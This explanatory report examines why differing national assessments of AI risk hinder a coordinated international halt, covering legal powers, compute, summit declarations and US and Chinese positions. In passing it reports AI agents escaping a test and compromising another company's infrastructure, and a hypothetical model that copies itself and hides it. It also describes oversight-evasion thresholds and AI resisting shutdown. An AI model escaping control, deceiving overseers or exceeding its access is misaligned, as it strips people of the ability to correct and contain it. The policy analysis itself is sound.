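# How differing government views of AI risk stand in the way of a coordinated halt

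## What is a coordinated halt, and why does it depend on each government's view of the risk?

A coordinated halt is a stop to some type of AI development or deployment that several governments order and enforce at about the same time. No group of governments has tried one. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) use the phrase in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* for a capability that governments might build in advance in case they need it. Much of the detailed work on halts comes from their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The institute wants a halt, so its technical analysis deserves more deference than its judgments about how much risk is tolerable.

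A halt order is a government's binding instruction to stop training, running or releasing an AI system. A second government mirrors that order by issuing a matching one at home. A coordinated halt could begin with a treaty, or with one government issuing a halt order and others mirroring it.

A coordinated halt would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The reason for it would be catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Part of that risk is misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help. Another part is loss of control, which the European Union's voluntary code of practice describes as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *The Law of Stop*, Perez's 2026 study of legal powers to shut down AI).

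A particular worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Two staff members at the American developer Anthropic wrote in a mid-2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, that AI had not reached this point, but that it could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for, which might make loss of control more likely.

### What a government could stop

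A developer first trains a model, then uses it inside the company, often for research on the next one, and may later release it to customers. A halt order could apply to any of these stages.

Anthropic voluntarily limited its training, research use and release of models in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. He said it had also paused some model launches and would wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model for research into more capable successors. A company can reverse choices like these whenever it likes, but it has no such choice under a halt order.

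An order that covers only releases would still allow much other AI work, including internal tests. In July 2026, according to Perez, some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of one such test, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face.

Training is by far the easiest stage to restrict. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model. That model is a file, about a terabyte for the leading open models, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses mainly on training.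 It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, but let people keep using existing models.

The best time to stop a dangerous model is before it exists, when it has not yet done any harm. A government that acts then is relying on a forecast, so its decision depends heavily on its national assessment, its own judgement of how likely an AI catastrophe is and how severe it would be.

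### Why one government cannot do it alone

In October 2026, *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, put 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Those shares might suggest that the US government could carry out most of a halt by itself.

But the remainder is large in absolute terms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. China's tenth would be roughly 1.7 million, though this estimate combines two datasets. A frontier training run uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips. China's chips are not all in one place or unused, but the total is far more than one run needs.

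A chip may also be in a different country from the company using it. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely, through the cloud. So a halt order in one country may affect a data centre whose tenant is in a second country and whose tenant's customers are in a third. Nearly all the leading chips are made by one Taiwanese firm, TSMC.

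AI development can also move abroad. A developer facing a halt at home could look for computing power in another country, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Gulf states are already offering energy and capital to attract developers. Researchers can emigrate, and chips cross borders even where the law forbids it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

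The race between AI developers is also close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues had estimated a year earlier that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They thought that even a pact between the United States and China, if nobody enforced it elsewhere, would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

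*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) allows for an exception. Strong export controls on chips, together with very strong security around model files, might preserve the American lead. The US government could then control frontier development through domestic rules, at least in the short term. However, the smuggling estimates cast doubt on whether export controls are strong enough, and a halt that depended on a lead of 6 to 12 months would last only about that long.

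Anthropic concluded that a meaningful pause needs well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. The company expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this coordination as an extremely complex process of arms control. A more sceptical commentary, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), argues that the obstacle is getting rival states to commit, rather than working out what to do.

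### Why an ally cannot simply copy the order

Governments that want to join another country's halt cannot simply reissue its order as their own. A halt order stops a company from running part of its business, and the company may well challenge it in court. The court will normally ask which domestic law gives the minister that power and whether the facts meet that law's conditions. Local officials have to establish those facts for themselves.

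Often the power is missing as well. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found binding requirements to stop anything in only seven. Just one binding provision, in the EU's AI Act, reaches the general-purpose models that sit underneath AI products. The main powers, and some notable gaps, look like this:

| Jurisdiction | Power to order a halt under AI law | Condition or limit |
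|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission may require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Covers availability on the market only |
| South Korea | Heads of central agencies may require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| South Korea | The science minister may order an operator to cease a violation | An investigation must first find a breach of safety duties |
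| Vietnam | State agencies may require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China | Regulators may suspend a generative AI service | The provider refuses to correct illegal content, or the circumstances are serious |
| Japan | None in its 2025 AI law | – |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, India | No binding AI statute as of July 2026 | – |

None of the conditions in the right-hand column is met simply because another government has decided to act. A Korean agency head who learned that the US government had stopped a model would still have to show imminent harm to life or physical safety, and a forecast of losing control in two years might not qualify. Vietnam's main power applies only after something has gone wrong. The EU could use its power over general-purpose models to take one off the European market, but not to stop anyone from training it.

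The EU's AI Act does require governments to mirror each other's restrictions in one situation. When one member state acts against a system that breaks the rules and the Commission finds the measure justified, every other member state must restrict that system too. This duty still depends on a finding by an institution whose authority all the members have accepted. The automatic duty also does not cover a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous, and an alarming new model might well fall into that category.

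Governments can use older laws that were not written for AI. The United States has no federal statute for stopping AI. When it used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, it disclosed no specific national-security finding that an ally could have checked or adopted. An ally in that position has to make its own case, possibly without seeing the evidence that persuaded the first government.

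### From evidence to decision

When a government considers ordering a halt, its officials first form a national assessment of the risk from evidence such as test results, incident reports and intelligence. They then compare that assessment with a halt threshold, which is the level of risk or the event at which the government would think a halt justified. Finally, the government decides whether to act, also considering the law, the cost, domestic politics and what other countries are likely to do.

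The summits that governments have held since 2023 have produced some common evidence. More than 100 experts wrote the second International AI Safety Report, which came out in February 2026, and its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out. Each government still decides for itself how serious the risk is and what to do about it.

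In a hypothetical case, a company from Norland trains a model in a data centre in Sudland, a friendly country. During a test, the model copies itself to an outside server and hides that it did so. Norland orders a halt and asks Sudland to order one too.

Sudland might refuse to halt for several reasons. One is that it has less evidence. The logs are secret, so Sudland's testers have only a two-page summary, while Norland's have read them in full. Even if Sudland got the logs, the two countries' assessments may still differ. Norland's advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if work continues, while Sudland's, who think the test was set up to provoke the behaviour, put it at 0.5%. If both settled on 2%, Norland would halt because its threshold is 1%, but Sudland, which is counting on AI to rescue its health service, would halt only at 10%. Even if they shared a threshold of 1%, Sudland's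 law might allow a halt only after a serious incident, or its cabinet might see no point in stopping because it expects a third country to carry on.

From outside, these refusals look much the same, and Sudland's explanation may not help to tell them apart. A government's stated view, meaning what it says in public about the risk, may be more or less alarmed than what its officials believe. A country courting investment in data centres has a reason to sound calm, while one that is behind in the race has a reason to sound alarmed, since a halt would hold back the leader. A government's actions are no more reliable as evidence of what it believes. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he builds it because the race would go on without him. A government could reason in the same way and push hard to develop AI that it privately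 fears.

Two governments may also disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept. Some experts call loss of control implausible while others find it likely enough to matter, according to the 2026 report, as summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Better evidence could narrow that gap, but it would do little to settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and they compare it with the nuclear industry, where society guards against dangers hundreds of times less likely. That is a value judgement, and someone can reject it without disputing the 10% figure.

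Scher and colleagues report that Amodei earlier estimated a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, a somewhat broader outcome than extinction. In November 2026 he nonetheless called pausing or halting AI's advance "infeasible and undesirable", as Lotz reported. Calling a halt undesirable means judging the risk against the drawbacks of halting, while calling it infeasible is a claim of fact, at least partly about whether others would stop. A government whose only objection was infeasibility might refuse a halt even if it put the risk at 25%, then agree once its rival signed.

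## How did stated views move from Bletchley in 2023 to Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026?

Governments have set out joint views on AI at four summits: Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. India and the European Union signed the main text at all four. The United States, China and Britain each signed three of the four.

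| Text | United States | China | Britain | Wording on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | A plan to identify thresholds for "severe" risk |
| Paris statement | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | None |
| New Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |

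The signatures do not fit well with the impression, from the last column, that governments lost their fear of AI in about fifteen months. The US government refused to sign the Paris text but later signed the New Delhi one, which contains even less about risk. China did not sign the Seoul text, which had the most specific language on losing control, but signed the Paris one, which had none.

### Bletchley: catastrophe without a number

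Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first meeting and called it the AI Safety Summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official text published by the UK Government, lists 28 countries and the EU as signatories, including the United States, China and India. New Zealand joined a year later. Of the four texts, this is the only one containing the word "catastrophic" that both the United States and China signed.

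In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in frontier AI, the most capable models. They traced the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

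The phrase "issues of control" is mild for a problem that might be permanent. In a comment on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people worried about AI catastrophe often write, graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it didn't mention AI takeover or human extinction.

The signatories gave no probability, which matters more for a halt than the tone. "Potential for" harm can describe a chance of one in ten or one in a million, so Norland and Sudland, the two imaginary countries that put the risk at 5% and 0.5%, could both have signed in good faith.

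The Bletchley signatories did not set a threshold or accept any duty to stop anything. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and similar measures. They also resolved to cooperate, and agreed that each government might classify risks differently, according to its own "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

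Bletchley was a reasonable place to start, provided that later meetings filled the gaps. The plan was to gather shared evidence first, then base national policies on it. Britain had just launched its AI Safety Institute to test models, and the summit commissioned a scientific report led by the researcher Yoshua Bengio, as a minister told the UK Parliament afterwards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that Bletchley was unique in that governments there took seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can match people at most mental work.

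### Seoul: the start of a threshold

At the AI Seoul Summit six months later, governments began work on the missing threshold. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying the point at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

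They described two abilities that might put a model over the line. The first was giving meaningful help to a non-state group that wanted to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second was evading human oversight, which a model might do by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. These descriptions are far more concrete than Bletchley's "issues of control", which makes them easier to test for. A tester can check, for example, whether a model copies itself to another server.

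Such thresholds could also suit governments that disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A minister who thinks one very unlikely can still accept self-copying by an AI system as a warning sign, because doing so doesn't commit anyone to a forecast.

Even so, a threshold for severe risk is well short of a threshold for a halt. The ministers defined severity as the level of risk before mitigation, so a developer whose model crossed the threshold could add safeguards and continue. They left open who would judge whether those safeguards were good enough, and what a government would do if they were not.

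China sent officials to the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories, though the EU signed and Ireland is a member. The day before, leaders had issued a narrower text, which the UK Government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Only ten countries and the EU backed it, and neither China nor India was among them.

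China's absence is hard to interpret. The government may have disliked the thresholds, or it may not have wanted to join the other countries, since the leaders' list consisted of the United States and its allies and partners. It seems unlikely that China objected to all thresholds, because the Beijing-based developer Zhipu had accepted the idea a day earlier.

Zhipu was one of 16 companies, along with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. Each would publish a framework setting out the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK Government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Bengio welcomed this as a promise to halt models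 that present extreme risks, and said other regulation would have to accompany it.

No government made a comparable promise in any of the four main texts. The companies' promise is a weak basis for a coordinated halt because it is voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". But it shows that developers in rival countries could accept the same conditional promise to stop. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

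### Paris: a new name and two refusals

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the change as a move from safety towards adoption. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The larger guest list made agreement harder, but it suited France, which was looking for investors and announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

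Severe risk became a marginal topic. In the RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that companies' safety frameworks and new security threats were discussed at hastily arranged events in hotels around the city, and that the scientific report was given a back room. He adds that the opening address included a suggestion that delegates could dismiss existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) as science fiction. His account may reflect his disappointment as a member of the AI safety community, but CSIS gives a similar picture, in which specialists kept discussing loss of control at side events while leaders talked about innovation.

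The word "safe" appears several times in the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), mostly in strings of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In the one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", the only kind of risk they named. They wrote nothing about weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm, and did not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready for the meeting.

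The Paris statement kept the word "safety" but no longer described what could go badly wrong. Its signatories praised the earlier summits, and *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the text as building on Bletchley and Seoul. CSIS therefore went slightly too far when it concluded that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

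#### Vance's speech

All the EU delegations had voted to endorse the Paris summit's statement by 6 February 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The US vice-president, JD Vance, addressed the summit on 11 February, so his speech cannot be the reason the statement was thin.

American pressure might still have come earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a *Times* report that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. The published text mentions the last two. If the report is right, France refused two of the three conditions and accepted the one that was easiest for it, since existential risk was already absent from its agenda.

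Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and he told the audience that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he thought heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to keep out competitors. He objected in particular to European rules on online content and data protection, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported the speech as an attack on Europe's approach.

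He never argued that a catastrophe was unlikely. He described holding a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution, and called such weapons dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty" in the right ones. He then included AI among things people might consider dangerous, and warned that holding back would endanger the future of the American project. Safety concerns did not all "go out the window", he added, "but focus matters".

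Vance said very little about the level of risk and a great deal about the drawbacks of restraint. A government that reasons this way has a high threshold for a halt, whatever level of risk it sees. He also promised to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from adversaries, so he did regard some AI as a threat, at least in foreign hands.

#### Why the United States and Britain refused

The Law Gazette reported that the US government declined to explain why it did not sign. CSIS attributes the refusal to sign to reported irritation at the emphasis on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, none of which has much to do with catastrophic risk.

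Britain gave the opposite sort of reason for refusing, which was that the statement had too little in it about danger. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), explained that Britain agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

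Not everyone believed the explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street insisted that the decision was about the national interest and "isn't about the US", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross's letter repeated the original reason almost word for word five months later, but a government that wanted to stay close to Washington would have done the same.

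There is better evidence that British ministers still worried about severe risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who had called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and something to avoid "at all costs".

China signed the Paris statement, although it had stayed out of the Seoul thresholds, while Britain refused, although its technology secretary had spoken of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign because the text was too vague. Whether a government signed therefore doesn't show how worried it was about catastrophe. Signing showed that a government could accept a broad text about access, jobs and sustainable development, and China had obvious reasons to like one that the United States was refusing.

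### What changed in Washington and London

Changes in United States domestic policy had more practical effect than the summits. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, two days before Bletchley opened. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and three weeks before Paris.

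The order never gave officials the power to halt a model. It gave them information for their national assessment, and after the revocation they depended more on what companies chose to show them. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal because, in the party's view, the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. In Paris, Vance said the plan that would follow would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The repeal shows that Trump and his party rejected a remedy, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was.

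The renamed institutes are a more mixed case. Days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. This was narrower than the old meaning of "safety", but it kept the work most closely related to catastrophic risk.

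The American institute, set up at the time of Bletchley, followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a break with regulation. The centre kept the job of testing models for dangers to national security, focusing on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The word "demonstrable" could matter a lot for a halt, because nobody can demonstrate the dangers of a model that does not exist yet. An institute that focuses on proven dangers can warn ministers that an existing model helps people make weapons, but it is less able to warn them that the next model may escape control.

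### New Delhi: almost everyone signs

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), and renamed it again, as the AI Impact Summit. Endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration rose after the meeting, from 88 on 21 February to 91 three days later (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. The United States, China, Britain, India and Russia are all on it.

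The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the New Delhi text. Most of it concerns access to computing power, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. The nearest thing to a statement on danger is in a section called "Secure and Trusted AI". At Bletchley in 2023, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". In a similar sentence in 2026, they wrote only that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

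The same paragraph was already in a draft dated 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text, so it was not weakened at the last minute. The Council of the European Union circulated that draft as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

The declaration also contains no obligations. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The companies' promises had changed too. At Seoul they had promised not to build models they could not make safe. One of their commitments at New Delhi concerned evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

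If the reported American objections to the Paris text were the real ones, the Trump administration did not have to change its views to sign the New Delhi text. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "environment", or mention the United Nations. The drafters instead included respect for national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures".

Britain's signature is harder to explain. It refused to sign the Paris statement, saying the text neglected the harder questions of national security, but a year later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not mention national security. Ministers may have stopped expecting these summits to deal with such questions. Or they may have thought it would look worse to be missing from a list of 90 countries that included the United States than it had to refuse alongside the United States in Paris. Either way, the reason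 Britain gave in 2025 cannot be its only criterion for signing.

### Did governments stop believing in the risk?

Several things suggest a loss of belief in the risks. The strong wording was dropped, an opening speech at Paris included the remark about science fiction, and the US government repealed its main safety order. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) quoted the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose as saying that AI "doomers" had been "sidelined in favor of a sunnier, more optimistic vision". But Roose was describing who had the summit's attention, which doesn't show how likely officials thought the risks were.

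Governments never wrote down how likely they thought a catastrophe was, at Bletchley or later, so it would be hard to establish from these texts that they came to think one less likely. The texts show at most that governments stopped mentioning the possibility.

The overlap between the lists of signatories is also evidence that governments did not stop believing in severe risk. Eighteen countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, signed all four texts at the time, or nineteen if New Zealand's late endorsement of Bletchley counts. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi led France and India throughout. If the texts reflected what governments believed, both governments must have thought severe risk serious enough to warrant thresholds in May 2024 but not worth mentioning nine months later. The evidence had not become more reassuring in the meantime. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that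 experts' scepticism about AGI was weakening during those months, as models passed one difficult test after another.

A change of host explains the pattern better. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on safety, Macron wanted investment in French AI, and India wanted wider access to the technology for developing countries, and each host got a declaration about its own subject. In the Seoul statement, the ministers who promised to work on thresholds were already calling the next meeting "the AI Action Summit in France", so the new name predates Trump's election by more than five months. France was already planning a different kind of summit when its ministers signed the most specific safety text of the series.

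Differences between the hosts do not fully explain the shift in stated views. The United States reversed its position under a new president, and its refusal to sign at Paris and its signature at New Delhi are both consistent with his administration's dislike of regulation and multilateral language. The growing number of countries attending probably mattered too. Most of the 90 countries at New Delhi have no frontier developer to restrain, and they had more to gain from a text about access to AI than from one about halting it.

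One could reasonably object that giving the risk low priority is itself evidence of doubting it, since a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would hardly let a host drop the subject from a declaration in favour of others. The argument has some force, but it applies to 2023 as well as 2025. Signing the Bletchley Declaration required no sacrifice and no estimate of the risk, so many of the 28 governments may have had no settled view to begin with. Those governments would not have stopped believing in the risk, but simply endorsed the host's concerns, first Britain's and later India's.

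The texts are stronger evidence that priorities and hosts changed than that governments stopped believing in the risk, though the United States is the least certain case. This should be only mildly comforting to anyone who wants a coordinated halt. A government that still thinks the risk is real but now cares more about investment has a higher threshold for a halt than before, and would refuse one just as firmly as a government that had stopped worrying. But its position may change faster when something frightening happens. In June 2026, sixteen months after Vance's speech and four months after signing a declaration that didn't contain the word "risk", the Trump administration used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

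## What do the United States and China now say about catastrophic AI risk?

In September 2026 the American president compared warnings about AI to hoaxes, and the Chinese president said that AI must always stay under human control. The two governments do differ, but less than these remarks suggest. American officials had already arranged to see the most capable models before release, while China was pushing to put AI into most of its economy. Neither leader proposed a coordinated halt in any of the statements below.

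### Trump: "not going to be putting on brakes"

Trump was responding to unusually public warnings about AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September one Anthropic researcher resigned over what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher still at the company estimated a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that they were slowing down. Trump played down the need to do so, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

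On 26 September, the day after Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. He likened the fear that "everybody's going to be dead" to climate change and to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, both of which he has called hoaxes. He said people who wanted brakes were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot".

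Only some of Trump's statements assess the risk itself. He denies the danger when he calls the warnings a hoax, but his argument that brakes would lose the United States its lead could appeal equally to a president who took the danger seriously. He makes this second argument more often. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) notes that he had resisted a slowdown because it would help China catch up, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarises his position as the view that beating China is the main thing that matters.

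Fear of losing a lead is a good argument against stopping alone but a weaker one against stopping together, since a rival that has also stopped training new models cannot easily catch up. But Trump doesn't want to work with China either. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on the same day. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he still held this position in early October, when he also announced a voluntary accord on AI concerns with the leaders of six large American technology companies.

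Trump sounded a little less dismissive in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. This is consistent with his September remarks if he believes AI can do harm but not that it could kill everyone.

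The claim that the United States leads "by a lot" is true of computing power, but Amodei thinks the lead in models is rarely more than a year. Neo Research, an independent safety group in Asia, judged in mid-2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro was three to six months behind the Western frontier. A president could refuse to halt alone either to protect the lead in chips or because the race in models seemed too close to risk slowing down.

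### What the administration does

Trump's officials have taken more precautions than his remarks suggest. In June 2026 he signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which the government tests frontier models and gets early access to those with advanced cyber capabilities, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Access can begin up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

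Trump pulled the order at the last minute and signed it only after Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, revived it the following week together with Susie Wiles, who is Trump's chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, had led the attempt to kill it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who thought the order was a mistake, called it "a fairly major win for the safety contingent within the Admin". Ball had no reason to flatter that contingent, so his comment is fairly good evidence that the administration holds more than one view of the risk.

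The order is weaker evidence about which risk these officials had in mind. Early access to a model that is good at hacking helps a government defend its networks and learn what it could use against others. Transformer mentions reports that the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations. So an official could support the order because frontier models are powerful, without worrying that people might lose control of them.

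The system also starts late in a model's development. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. Recursive self-improvement would probably begin inside a company before it applied to release a model, so an agency that sees models only in the 30 days before release could miss the whole process.

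The government can still compel companies under a voluntary system. In the same month as the order, it made Anthropic withdraw two models, and Lawfare's analysis describes the overall result as licensing in practice. But outsiders cannot see how officials decide. Ball complained that the administration was classifying the details, and *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. An ally that wanted to know the American threshold for a halt would have little evidence besides the president's speeches, which are a poor guide to what his officials do.

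### Congress has its own assessment

Many members of Congress talk about AI in terms that Trump rejects. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that powerful systems "can go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways, or even resist human intervention" (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Lieu worked with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, on a bill that is one of several proposals.

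| Bill | Sponsors | Main provision | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and federal officials may step in when a system is causing harm | No law yet |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (Republican) | Developers must install a way for humans to shut a system down | Blocked in the Senate in September |
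| Stop Rogue AI Act | Lawler (Republican), Gottheimer (Democrat) | National standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access | No law yet |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Licensed auditors judge whether a developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate | Discussion draft in June |

The Kill Switch Act matters most for a halt because it would give the homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence a power that federal law does not now provide. But they could use it only when a system was causing harm, so it would be of little use against a model still in training. All three work for the president, so even if Congress passed the law, a president who thought the danger was a hoax could discourage them from using the power.

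The Great American AI Act would come closer to judging companies before anything went wrong, since auditors would assess whether their precautions were good enough. The June draft gave nobody the power to make a company follow the auditors' advice, although an aide to Lori Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. In exchange, the sponsors wanted to bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

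Some people who want regulation dislike the idea of a kill switch. Bill Gates argued that lawmakers should require monitoring instead, because AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down. His objection would no longer apply if AI systems gained that ability.

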